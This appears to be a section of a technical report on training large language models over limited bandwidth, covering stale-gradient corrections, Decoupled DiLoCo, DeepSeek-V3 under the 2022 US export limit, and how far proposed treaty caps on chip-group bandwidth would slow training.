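*One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) compared ten optimizers at PipeDream-2BW's constant staleness of 1. AdamW was among the worst. In a model with 360 million parameters, the delay raised AdamW's loss from 2.612 to 2.890, but Muon's only from 2.578 to 2.590.

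Narayanan and colleagues had found little harm from the same delay with Adam. The two results are hard to reconcile, but different training settings may explain some of the gap. Zmushko and colleagues found that smaller batches greatly reduced the harm and higher learning rates often increased it.

They also question the explanation for why the Nesterov method works, because raising the momentum made training more robust even with optimizers that do not look ahead. They suggest that high momentum helps because it averages over many past gradients, so a single stale one matters less.

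They reduced the remaining harm with a correction based on error feedback. When a late gradient arrives, the optimizer can work out which update it should have made one step earlier. It therefore applies the new update twice, once for the current step and once for the previous step, and takes back the older update that it used at the time. If u(t) is the update based on the gradient from step t, the rule is

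w(t+1) = w(t) − 2u(t−1) + u(t−2).

This requires storing one more number per weight. It reduced Muon's gap from 0.012 to 0.005 and AdamW's from 0.278 to 0.028.

The largest test used Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The synchronous run ended at a loss of 1.906, and the corrected asynchronous run matched it. The first three rows of the table come from Ajanthan and colleagues, and the others from Zmushko and colleagues. Perplexities in the first three rows were converted to losses. The two groups used different data, so losses are comparable only within a row.

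| Method | Parameters | Stages | Staleness | Synchronous loss | Asynchronous loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PipeDream, AdamW | 134 million | 8 | 0–7 | 3.42 | 4.60 |
| PipeMare | 134 million | 8 | 0–7 | 3.42 | 4.27 |
| PipeDream, NAdam with momentum 0.99 | 134 million | 8 | 0–7 | 3.42 | 3.32 |
| PipeDream, Muon with correction | 135 million | 4 | 0–3 | 2.841 | 2.840 |
| PipeDream, Muon with correction | 135 million | 16 | 0–15 | 2.841 | above 2.87 |
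| Two versions, AdamW | 360 million | Any | 1 | 2.612 | 2.890 |
| Two versions, Muon | 360 million | Any | 1 | 2.578 | 2.590 |
| Two versions, Muon | 10 billion | Any | 1 | 1.906 | 1.911 |
| Two versions, Muon with correction | 10 billion | Any | 1 | 1.906 | 1.906 |

Small gaps can cancel out the gain in speed. By the scaling law used earlier, making up for the 0.012 gap with Muon takes about 10 percent more computation. In an uncapped cluster, the running example gains about as much by eliminating idle time, so asynchronous updates would be worthwhile there only with the correction or in a larger model where the gap is smaller.

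Muon also makes activations harder to compress, which is a drawback for a trainer under a bandwidth cap. Activations are easier to compress with AdamW, but even with the correction, its gap of 0.028 corresponds to about 25 percent more computation.

### Staleness in deep pipelines

PipeDream-2BW is not always an option, because a small batch may not contain enough microbatches. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (Jung, Shin and Lee, 2026) studies pipelines that update after every microbatch, in which staleness grows with depth. Without a remedy for staleness, a 95-million-parameter model learned 5.8 times more slowly when split into 32 stages than with one. When each layer had its own stage, models made larger by adding layers ended up with a higher loss than the smaller ones.

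They trace the problem to the way Adam treats each weight separately. The direction in which the loss curves most sharply usually involves many weights. Adam can't shorten its steps along that direction without affecting its steps along others, so the weights swing back and forth across a valley in the loss. If a gradient arrives after the weights have swung to the other side, it pushes them further from the bottom.

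Their remedy, *basis rotation*, estimates the main directions of curvature for each weight matrix and applies Adam's scaling along those directions. With basis rotation, the model needed 1.27 times as many steps with 32 stages as with one, compared with 4.24 times for the best earlier method. In a 3-billion-parameter model, basis rotation reached the same loss as the best earlier asynchronous method in 82 percent fewer steps. The comparison of optimizers by Zmushko and colleagues supports the explanation. SOAP, which also rotates the directions before scaling, lost only 0.027 from a one-step delay, about a tenth as much as AdamW.

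But an improved asynchronous method may still be no better than waiting. A synchronous pipeline with 32 stages also takes 1.27 times as long as one without idle time if each batch has about 115 microbatches, and this ratio falls with more microbatches. Most of these tests used only 1 billion tokens, so they do not show whether the remaining harm grows or shrinks in a long run.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

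Replicas also wait for each other. Streaming DiLoCo lets them train while their weight changes are in transit, but they must stay synchronized, so a failure in one can delay the rest. DiLoCoX applies each round's changes one round late but still combines those from all the replicas. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, from Google DeepMind, lets each replica train at its own speed.

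A central program, the *syncer*, runs on ordinary processors and keeps a shared copy of the model. The model consists of 24 fragments, and the syncer combines one of them at each step, as follows:

1. Each replica reports how many steps and tokens it has completed since its last update of the fragment.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of replicas, the *quorum*, have reported. In most of the tests, one was enough.
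3. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for others to join. This *grace window* is short enough that the exchange still finishes within two training steps.
4. It collects the fragment from the replicas that reported and averages their changes. A replica counts for more if it has processed more tokens in total and more tokens per step.
5. It applies DiLoCo's outer update and sends the new fragment to all the replicas, which overwrite their own copies with it.

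The replicas continue training throughout. A replica that has been offline for a long time copies the current weights from a healthy one and rejoins. This asynchrony differs from PipeDream's because every gradient inside a replica is fresh, and only the information about other replicas' progress is out of date.

The paper tests the method in a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With ordinary data parallelism that can drop failed chips and continue, the cluster spends 58 percent of its time on useful training. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight replicas raises this to 88 percent, because a failure interrupts only one replica.

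To measure the effect on quality, the team trained models with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. These runs used real chips, though far fewer than in the simulation, and reproduced the simulated failures. Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 percent on text tests and 58.6 percent on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 percent for data parallelism. The time savings come from the simulation and depend on its assumptions about failures.

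Another test trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens, using a mix of two generations of Google's TPU chips. The slowest of the eight replicas ran 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team added another 10 percent of random variation.

| Quorum | Grace window | Useful time | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 replicas | No | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 replica | No | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
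| 1 replica | Yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the syncer usually combined changes from only one replica at a time, and the model became much worse. A short wait recovered nearly all of the lost quality without leaving any chips idle.

Replicas can also join for part of a run. When four times the usual number of chips were available for part of the training, adding the extra chips as new replicas cut the total time by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for data parallelism. In a test with a 12-billion-parameter model, eight replicas in four regions of the United States trained about as fast as eight in one data centre. Data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 times slower, although the paper calls that comparison somewhat contrived because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for it.

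Decoupled DiLoCo is designed more for reliability than for very slow links. It exchanges each fragment every 24 steps. At that interval, each group in the running example would send weight changes at about 1.3 Gbit/s even with 4-bit numbers, which exceeds Lucid Computing's cap. Exchanging each fragment every 100 steps would reduce this to 0.32 Gbit/s. If a replica spans four groups, its stages still have to wait for each other's activations, and a failure in one group stops the other three until that group recovers.

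## Training under the 2022 export limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth

From October 2022 to October 2023, the United States used the speed of the connections between AI chips to decide which chips companies could sell to China without a licence. Nvidia designed chips with slower connections to fit the rule, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of the strongest open models of 2024 on 2,048 of them. No other government limit on bandwidth has had a comparable test.

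### The 600 GB/s threshold

The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) applied to chips that met two conditions. The first was a bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s, summed over all inputs and outputs except connections to working memory. The second was a processing score of at least 4,800. This score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800.

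The rule covered only chips that met both the computing speed and bandwidth thresholds, so Nvidia could leave the speed alone and reduce only the bandwidth. Fortune (2023) reports that the company had been expecting $400 million in quarterly sales from China. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reports that Chinese sellers were advertising the first adapted chip, the A800, by early November. Its connections carried 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for the A100, the chip it was based on. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* reports that Nvidia stressed that buyers could not reprogram the A800 to reach the threshold, since the rule also covered chips that could be reprogrammed to do so.

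The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. Data Center Dynamics put its bandwidth at around 300 GB/s, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek engineers who trained on the chip, gives 400 GB/s, down from 900 GB/s for the H100. The H800 could still perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score of about 15,800 was more than three times the threshold, so only its slower connections kept it outside the rule.

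In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it was dropping bandwidth as a criterion. BIS explains in the new rule that some chips the old rule didn't cover had "nearly comparable AI model training capability". (In one reply to a public comment in the same document, BIS says it kept the bandwidth test, but the new criteria don't contain one.) Data-centre chips with a score of 4,800 or more were now controlled whatever their bandwidth, including the A800 and H800. Chips with lower scores could also need a licence if they packed a lot of performance into a small area, because buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips to get the same computing power.

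BIS dropped the bandwidth limit for individual chips and, in the same document, suggested the far stricter 1 GB/s limit for sets of up to 256 chips.

### Slower links inside a server

An H800 server has eight chips, connected by Nvidia's NVLink. The 400 GB/s figure counts both directions, so each chip can send 200 GB/s to the others, compared with 450 GB/s for an H100. In practice, an H800 can send about 160 GB/s.

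Each of DeepSeek's chips had its own 400 Gbit/s (50 GB/s) network card for traffic between servers. Zhao and colleagues describe these cards as compensation for the slower NVLink, but the uncapped H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B had network connections of the same speed. The export rule slowed only the links inside a server, whereas the treaty proposals would slow only the links between groups of chips.

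### How DeepSeek arranged the run

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. In all but the first three layers, a router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a pipeline of 16 stages, with each layer's experts spread over 64 chips in eight servers.

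DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism because the H800's slower NVLink made it inefficient. By a rough calculation, splitting each layer across all eight chips in a server would have required each chip to send about 100 KB per token per layer to sum the partial results. This would have taken nearly half as long as the computation itself on H800s, compared with about a fifth as long on H100s.

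Without tensor parallelism, each chip must store more of the intermediate results for the tokens it processes. DeepSeek saved memory by recomputing some quick operations in the backward pass, storing many activations as 8-bit numbers, and keeping Adam's running averages as 16-bit numbers. It still used tensor parallelism for serving, where a fast reply matters more.

The other main changes reduced traffic between servers. A token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, and would be in about 5.3 on average if the router picked them at random. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers. The router ranks the servers by how well their best experts suit the token, selects four, and picks eight experts from those. The token's vector crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips. This halves the traffic compared with sending a separate copy to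 each expert, but a token cannot always use the eight experts that suit it best.

DeepSeek also sent vectors to the experts as 8-bit numbers. The results came back as 16-bit numbers, because rounding them to 8 bits did more harm, so total expert traffic fell by only a quarter. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss with DeepSeek's 8-bit methods stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit numbers. Making up a 0.25 percent gap would take about 5 percent more computation by the scaling law used earlier, though DeepSeek considers the gap small enough to be chance.

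Zhao and colleagues also tried compressing the returning vectors, using a format with levels spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. With 10 bits per number, it worked about as well as 16-bit numbers in models with around 7 billion parameters. They did not adopt it, because encoding and decoding could add 50 to 100 percent to the communication overhead. The added overhead would matter little under a treaty cap, where sending takes far longer than encoding.

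DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processor cores on each H800, or 15 percent, for communication. These cores forwarded data between the network and NVLink, added up the experts' results and converted number formats. Their matrix-multiplication units sat idle during this work. When the model was being served, the network cards handled expert traffic without using any of the cores.

Even with these savings, expert traffic between servers was by far the largest flow, at up to 10 MB per token. Crossing all 15 pipeline boundaries in both directions required only about 0.43 MB per token.

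The export limit had little effect on this traffic because the bottleneck was the network between servers, not NVLink. NVLink could pass on 3.2 copies of a vector in the time the network took to deliver one, and a token that used eight experts in four servers needed only two copies per server. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the model could have used up to 13 experts per token with the same communication overhead.

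### DualPipe

Sending expert traffic still took about as long as computing. Doing one after the other would have left the chips waiting about half the time. DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, *DualPipe*, avoids this by pairing the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another on the same chips.

DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule divides each pass through a stage into four parts: attention, sending vectors to the experts, the experts' computation, and returning the results. While the chips compute attention for one microbatch, the network carries another microbatch's vectors to or from the experts, and then the two swap. DeepSeek tuned by hand how many cores handled computation and how many handled communication so that the transfers would finish in time.

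DualPipe also feeds microbatches in from both ends of the pipeline. The chips that hold the first stage also hold the last, those that hold the second also hold the fifteenth, and so on. Both ends can therefore start working at the beginning of a step. Like the zero-bubble schedules, DualPipe postpones computing some of the weight gradients to fill idle time.

The report gives formulas for the idle time under each schedule. If there are 16 stages and a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, with half of it spent on weight gradients, each set of chips is idle for the length of 45 forward passes per step under 1F1B, 15 under a zero-bubble schedule and 14 under DualPipe, ignoring communication. Feeding the pipeline from both ends therefore saves little idle time by itself, and DualPipe's main advantage is that it hides the expert traffic.

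In practice, a training step took 19.9 seconds. The chips were idle for 2.1 seconds of that, or 10 percent. They spent 14 seconds in the phase where forward and backward passes overlap.

DualPipe's main drawback is that the chips have to hold two copies of every stage. DeepSeek could fit the second copy because it had spread the experts so widely that each chip held only about 0.6 billion expert parameters per stage. A dense model, with no experts to spread, would need much more memory for the second copy.

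### Comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B came out in the same year and trained on similar numbers of tokens. Utilization here means the useful operations a chip performs per second as a share of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not list chip-hours for the 405B model in its discussion of efficiency, so the table's figure is Meta's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations divided by the measured speed.

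| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | Up to 16,384 H100s |
| NVLink, both directions | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Network connection per chip | 400 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Operations per token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion |
| Useful operations per second per chip | 385–432 trillion | 400 trillion |
| Utilization | 39–44% | 41% |
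| Chip-hours of pre-training | 2.66 million | About 26 million |

DeepSeek's ranges come from two ways of counting the work in attention. The lower figure in each range leaves out comparisons between a token and the tokens after it, which a language model doesn't use.

The tenfold difference in chip-hours is almost no evidence about the effect of bandwidth, because DeepSeek-V3 needs about a tenth of the operations per token and the chips in the two runs performed useful operations at about the same speed.

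Utilization is more informative, but measuring it against the H800's 16-bit peak makes DeepSeek's run look more efficient than it was. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Measured against the 8-bit peak, its utilization would be 19 to 22 percent. The fair figure lies between the two, because attention and a few other operations still used more precise numbers. Meta's run used 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek should have been well ahead in operations per second if everything else had been equal.

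Slower NVLink can explain only part of that shortfall. Expert traffic over the ordinary network, which a dense model like Llama does not have, would have been just as heavy on H100s. Meta's utilization was also reduced, because it used eight times as many chips with a fixed batch size, which left each replica fewer sequences to process. On 8,192 chips, its utilization was 43 percent.

Training the same model on both kinds of chip would measure the slowdown directly, but we can estimate it roughly for Llama. Meta used tensor parallelism across the eight chips in each server. Switching to H800s would have added about 13 percent to Llama's training time, assuming that NVLink reaches 80 percent of its nominal speed on both chips and that none of the tensor-parallel traffic overlaps with computation. DeepSeek's redesign suggests that a developer who adapts to the limit would lose less time.

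*FLM-101B* (2023) describes training a 101-billion-parameter model on 24 servers with eight A800s each. That run did use tensor parallelism, and its utilization was at least 51.3 percent throughout. The A800's one-third cut in bandwidth evidently did not prevent efficient training at that size.

The number of chips probably limited DeepSeek more than the connections between them did. Its network design had room for 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues say that policy and regulatory constraints held the cluster to just over 2,000. That eightfold difference matters far more than the 13 percent slowdown from the connections.

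### From the export limit to a treaty cap

The export limit left the H800 with 44 percent of the H100's NVLink bandwidth. The treaty proposals are thousands of times stricter. The network cards in one of DeepSeek's servers could send a combined 400 GB/s, while Lucid Computing's cap would allow 0.125 GB/s for a rack with nine times as many chips. That is 3,200 times less per group and about 29,000 times less per chip. At the speed of the actual run, expert traffic used as much as 120 GB/s of each server's bandwidth, almost 1,000 times what Lucid's cap would allow for the whole rack.

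DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that trainers could work around a treaty cap. Limiting each token to four servers halved the expert traffic, and using 8-bit numbers cut the remainder by a quarter. Overlapping communication with computation can at most double the speed. Even if all three gains applied in full, they would offset only about a fivefold cut in bandwidth.

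## Training speed under the caps proposed for verification

The running example splits Llama 3.1 405B over four groups of 64 H100s. Each boundary between groups needs 11 Gbit/s in each direction, so a middle group, which has two boundaries, sends 22 Gbit/s. Exchanging 4-bit weight changes every 100 steps adds 0.32 Gbit/s. Dividing these rates by a cap gives the slowdown.

### The running example under three caps

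The table gives the slowdown under three caps. For each cap, the first row counts only activations and their gradients and applies the cap to each link. The second row also counts the weight changes and applies the cap to everything a group sends.

| Cap | Traffic counted | No compression | 4-fold activation compression | 100-fold activation compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | Activations, per link | None | None | None |
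| 25 Gbit/s | Both flows, per group | None | None | None |
| 1 Gbit/s | Activations, per link | 11 | 2.8 | None |
| 1 Gbit/s | Both flows, per group | 22 | 5.8 | None |
| 10 Mbit/s | Activations, per link | 1,100 | 280 | 11 |
| 10 Mbit/s | Both flows, per group | 2,200 | 580 | 54 |

At 25 Gbit/s, MIRI's threshold for counting machines as one cluster, the run keeps its full speed even with uncompressed activations. A cap at that level would slow the run only if the trainer exchanged 16-bit weight gradients at every step. Activations and gradients together would then need about 152 Gbit/s, and the run would take six times as long.

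Under a 1 Gbit/s cap on each group's total traffic, training time depends on how much the activations are compressed. The run takes about nine months without a cap. With the cap, it would take 16 years with 16-bit activations and more than four years with 4-bit ones. With 100-fold compression, it would still take nine months.

At 10 Mbit/s, a training run would take about 40 years even with 100-fold compression. This is a 54-fold slowdown, of which weight changes account for 32 and activations for 22. Using as few stages as possible, as advised earlier, would now make training slower. With two stages instead of four, the activations would need only a quarter of the bandwidth, but there would be twice as many replicas and each group would hold twice as many weights, so the slowdown would rise to about 72-fold. With four stages, combining the replicas every 500 steps instead of every 100 would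 reduce the slowdown to about 28-fold, but the replicas would drift further apart.

The table's compressed columns are based mainly on tests of models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and researchers dispute how much 100-fold compression harms training. Nobody has published a run that combines either kind of compression with rare weight exchanges at 405 billion parameters. The table also leaves out any extra tokens needed to reach the same loss, so a compressed run that needed them would take longer than the table shows.

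### The aim of a hundredfold slowdown

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, aim for a cap that slows training about 100-fold. They start from ordinary data parallelism with Llama 3.1 405B, in which each group of 128 H100s has to send 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s. They then assume that better methods could make the exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which reduces the required bandwidth to 13.1 MB/s. Their illustrative limit is a hundredth of that, about 1 Mbit/s. It would still be enough for serving text, because they estimate that the same group serving Llama takes in at most 85 KB/s, or 0.7 Mbit/s.

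That calculation covers only traffic between replicas, so the paper estimates pipeline speed separately, for a model 128 times as deep as Llama, with a width of 5,000, spread over 128 groups. A 1 Mbit/s link would carry 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, which the paper describes as about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

The comparison makes the cap look far more effective than it is, because the imagined model is 128 times larger than Llama. Without a cap, the imagined model would process only about 20,000 tokens per second on the same chips, so the cap slows it about 16-fold. A model that large would probably be wider too, and at Llama's width of 16,384, the slowdown would be about 53-fold with a cap on each link and just over 100-fold with a cap on each group's total. The suggested limit can therefore reach the target against the strongest compression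 reported so far, but only barely.

### MIRI's prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real chips in July 2026. Their cluster had two nodes with two A100s each, joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. They ran training and inference on it, recorded the traffic between the nodes and looked for a threshold that would separate the two workloads.

| Workload | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|
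| Ordinary training, Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model | 2–3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo with 500 local steps, Llama 3.1 8B | None for most of the run, with bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Image generation, one image every two seconds | Bursts of about 700 KB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 KB/s on average |

The bandwidth needed for text generation and for ordinary training differs by a factor of more than 100,000. Image generation comes closest to the proposed threshold of 1 MB/s, while generating short videos needs less bandwidth because the chips compute for longer between transfers. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the threshold.

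DiLoCo reduced the total data sent from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still detected the training because each exchange sent data at far above 1 MB/s, and inference never produced bursts of that size.

The test measured only detection, but the reported totals allow a rough estimate of how much a cap would slow training. At 2 GB/s, the ordinary run must have taken about 80 minutes. Sending DiLoCo's 100 GB through a hard limit of 1 MB/s would take about 28 hours, so the limit would have made this run at least 20 times slower. That is well short of a 100-fold slowdown, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin used only a basic version of DiLoCo. They say they do not know whether a dangerous training run could work with much less traffic.

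They acknowledge that the prototype has other limits. Production systems spread a model over dozens of chips and combine several kinds of parallelism, whereas the prototype's models fit on one or two chips. The inference tests left out common optimizations, and real services may produce more traffic. The monitor was ordinary software with no protection against tampering. The most important gap for this topic is that the DiLoCo test kept a whole replica inside each node, so it provides no evidence about models that have to be split between groups, where a cap should work best.

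They also leave open whether a cap would hinder reinforcement learning or low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA). In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run over the internet, used four times as much computing power to generate answers as to train on them. The answers can come from a version of the model two to five training steps old, so the groups that generate them don't have to wait for every update.

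A low cap would still interfere with training, because the generating groups need new weights from time to time. At one byte per weight, a copy of Llama 3.1 405B takes 54 minutes to send at 1 Gbit/s and almost four days at 10 Mbit/s. Either cap would delay updates for a trainer who sends new weights every few minutes.

LoRA is harder to limit. It freezes the model's weights and trains two thin matrices alongside each large one. At a width of 16,384 and a typical rank of 16, these add about 0.2 percent to the parameter count, or 0.8 billion parameters for Llama. The frozen weights need no gradients or running averages, so the whole model takes about 0.8 terabytes and fits easily in one group of 64 H100s. If several groups train copies, each exchange is 1.6 GB, which takes 13 seconds at 1 Gbit/s and about 20 minutes at 10 Mbit/s. With local steps between exchanges, neither cap would slow the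 run much. LoRA normally adapts an existing model, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin list its use in pretraining as a question that still needs study.

### Lucid Computing's estimate

Lucid Computing has published the most detailed estimate of training speed for a model larger than today's frontier models. It applies the cap of 1 Gbit/s per rack to Lucid's hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 60 trillion parameters. An AI system, Claude, generated the appendix that contains the calculations, so the arithmetic needs checking. Lucid had also not yet built the design or had anyone try to break it.

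The appendix uses one formula for all its pipeline results:

slowdown = T · 2(S − 1) · v / (p · W).

Without a cap, the run processes T tokens per second for each rack it uses. S is the number of stages, v is the size of one token's vector in bytes, and W is the cap in bytes per second. The term p is the share of deliveries that reach a rack able to use them, and it equals 1 without random routing.

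Lucid puts T at 12,000. At 8 bytes per parameter, the model needs 36 racks. Each vector of 16-bit values takes 32,768 bytes, so the cap alone slows training by a factor of 12,000 × 70 × 32,768 / 125,000,000, or 220. A middle rack sends slightly more than the average rack, which raises the factor to 226. The formula is sound for activations and agrees with the traffic formula used for the running example.

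#### Why random routing hurts a pipeline

In Lucid's design, racks cannot contact each other directly. All incoming data passes through a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen rack. This has little effect on answering users' questions, because every rack holds the same model.

A pipeline, however, needs to send each microbatch to a rack that holds the next layers. If one rack in 16 holds them, a delivery to a random rack succeeds one time in 16. The other 15 deliveries use up capped bandwidth at racks that can't use the data. Useful traffic therefore falls to a sixteenth of what the cap allows.

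The trainer could avoid this by storing every stage on every rack, but the racks don't have enough memory, which is why the run needed a pipeline. The value of p is roughly one rack's memory divided by the memory the whole model needs in training. For the 60-trillion-parameter model, it is 1/36 if the racks use only their fast memory, or 1/16 if they also use their slower memory.

The penalty is smaller for smaller models. A model with 12 trillion parameters, twice Lucid's estimate for Claude Fable, would need only about 96 terabytes, which would reduce the penalty from between 16 and 36 to between 3 and 7.

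Random routing also makes serving less efficient. Successive requests in a conversation reach different racks, so each request has to include the whole conversation so far, and the new rack has to process it again. Web searches and other tools have to run outside the racks. Lucid thinks developers could adapt with modest re-engineering but says the effect on performance needs more research.

#### Where the floor of 350 comes from

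Lucid's headline figure is a slowdown of at least 350-fold. It and the 220-fold figure are based on different assumptions about the trainer, so adding a routing penalty to the 220-fold figure does not produce it. The lower bound is for a trainer that compresses activations 4-fold and uses the slower memory to fit the model into 16 racks. The table applies the appendix's formula to both layouts, and the last row extends it to 100-fold compression.

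| Racks per replica | Activation compression | Cap alone | Cap and random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | None | 220 | 7,800 |
| 36 | 4-fold | 55 | 1,960 |
| 16 | None | 94 | 1,500 |
| 16 | 4-fold | 24 | 370 |
| 16 | 100-fold | None | 15 |

Most of the 350-fold slowdown therefore comes from random routing. If the routing did not work as intended, the same trainer would face a slowdown of about 25-fold, as the appendix acknowledges. The appendix also gives a 140-fold slowdown for a more extreme case, with 8-fold compression and an unusually narrow model. It does not cover 100-fold compression, which Pluralis had already reported for small models.

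The appendix also contains an error in the opposite direction. It leaves out the exchange of weight changes between replicas on the grounds that 2 MB per token is negligible. But with 4-fold compression and 16 racks, the activations and their gradients total only 0.25 MB per token over the whole pipeline. The 2 MB figure also seems too high. Under the appendix's own assumptions of 4 million tokens per replica per step, 100 local steps and 8-bit numbers, the weight changes come to about 0.3 MB per token. That is still more than the activations and gradients, and including it would raise the floor from 370 to more than 800.

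This matters even more if 100-fold activation compression works. The activations would then just fit under the cap, but the weight changes would not. Sending them as 4-bit numbers every 100 steps would by itself slow the run about 14-fold. The total slowdown would be about 15-fold with the cap alone and about 250-fold if random routing obstructed both flows equally. The model's many experts make the cap more effective here, because the replicas have to exchange weight changes for all of them.

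Lucid's assumed chip speed is another weak point. Lucid assumes that each rack runs at 40 percent of a peak of 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the same rack at 162 quadrillion 16-bit operations, which implies about 324 quadrillion with 8-bit numbers. Lucid probably used Nvidia's figure for the special case where half the numbers in a matrix are zero. With the lower speed, the 220-fold slowdown falls to about 100 and the floor of 370 to about 170. The ratio falls because the uncapped run would be slower, while the capped run would take just as long, since the links determine its speed.

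### Deterrence and erosion

A cap can deter a violation by making it too expensive or too slow, even if the violation remains possible. At a slowdown of 370, Lucid's reference run would take 41,000 rack-years instead of 110. A secret fleet of 10,000 racks would need four years to finish it, and Lucid estimates that diverting those chips from other work would cost $50–100 billion. A government would struggle to hide a project that large for four years.

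With a 15-fold slowdown, the same run would take about 1,650 rack-years, so 1,000 racks could finish it in 20 months. At Lucid's prices, the chip time would cost $2–4 billion. A determined government could afford that, though the cap would still be a nuisance.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin reject the objection that a violator could train for longer, because a reasonable limit would slow training by something like 100-fold. Their answer is right if the cap slows even the best available method that much. In the running example, Lucid's cap doesn't slow any of the methods in the table that much.

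Using more chips can also make up for a slowdown, but with diminishing returns. Offsetting a 22-fold slowdown in the running example would take about 90,000 H100s instead of 4,096, arranged as 352 replicas instead of 16. So many replicas would drift further apart, and their combined batch would be far larger than any that developers have found efficient. In Rahman's simulations, too, the cost of a given amount of training rises as bandwidth falls, gradually at first and then steeply.

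One argument against caps is that methods for training over slow connections have improved quickly. Epoch AI calculated that training DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism over a 60 Mbit/s home internet connection would take about 5,000 years. But after reviewing more than 100 papers on local steps, compression and related methods, it concluded in December 2025 that bandwidth would not limit the size of training runs over the internet any time soon. It expected the main obstacle to be gathering enough chips, since the largest of these runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train frontier models. A government or company that violates a treaty may already have enough chips, in which case this obstacle would not stop it from getting around a cap.

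But the argument is weaker for pipelines than for replicas. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that new methods often cut synchronisation between replicas by as much as 500-fold, but that it was still unclear whether pipeline or tensor parallelism could improve as much. The disputed 100-fold results for pipelines come closest to answering this. Kryś and colleagues also point out that these methods change how developers can use chips but don't reduce the number they need.

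### How a cap could be reset

If training methods improve, a regulator can lower the cap. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be necessary and see it as an advantage of limits in network equipment over limits built into chips. To set the new cap, the regulator would estimate the traffic that the best known method needs at full speed and divide it by the desired slowdown. The next table does this for a middle group in the running example, with a target slowdown of 100-fold and a cap on the group's total traffic.

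| Best method available to the trainer | Traffic at full speed | Cap for a 100-fold slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit activations, weight gradients exchanged every step | 152 Gbit/s | 1.5 Gbit/s |
| 16-bit activations, 4-bit weight changes every 100 steps | 22 Gbit/s | 220 Mbit/s |
| 4-bit activations, same weight changes | 5.8 Gbit/s | 58 Mbit/s |
| 100-fold activation compression, same weight changes | 0.54 Gbit/s | 5.4 Mbit/s |
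| Both flows ten times smaller again | 54 Mbit/s | 0.54 Mbit/s |

The cap can go only as low as the traffic needed for serving. Scaled to 64 H100s, Scher and Thiergart's estimate for Llama is 0.34 Mbit/s of text, or about 1 Mbit/s with the factor of three that Lucid allows for encryption and formatting. A cap of 5.4 Mbit/s would therefore not slow text services. If methods improved more than about fivefold beyond 100-fold compression, a cap could no longer both slow training 100-fold and allow text at full speed. Systems that serve more tokens per chip would need a higher minimum cap.

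Faster chips do not close this gap by themselves, because they increase both the tokens a group can serve and the tokens it can train on. The gap depends on how much data has to move in or out of a group for each token. A token of text takes at most 17 bits, while an activation vector at Llama's width takes 262,144 bits, or about 2,600 after 100-fold compression. Scher and Thiergart think it unlikely that better training methods will close the gap completely, although they wrote before anyone had reported 100-fold compression.

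Images and other large files limit how low a cap can be set. Scher and Thiergart suggest reserving most groups for text and monitoring the others more closely. If Lucid's text racks had a cap of 6 MB/s, the most that Lucid expects text to need, every slowdown caused by the cap would be about 20 times larger. For example, the 15-fold slowdown with 100-fold activation compression would become about 300-fold, even without random routing.

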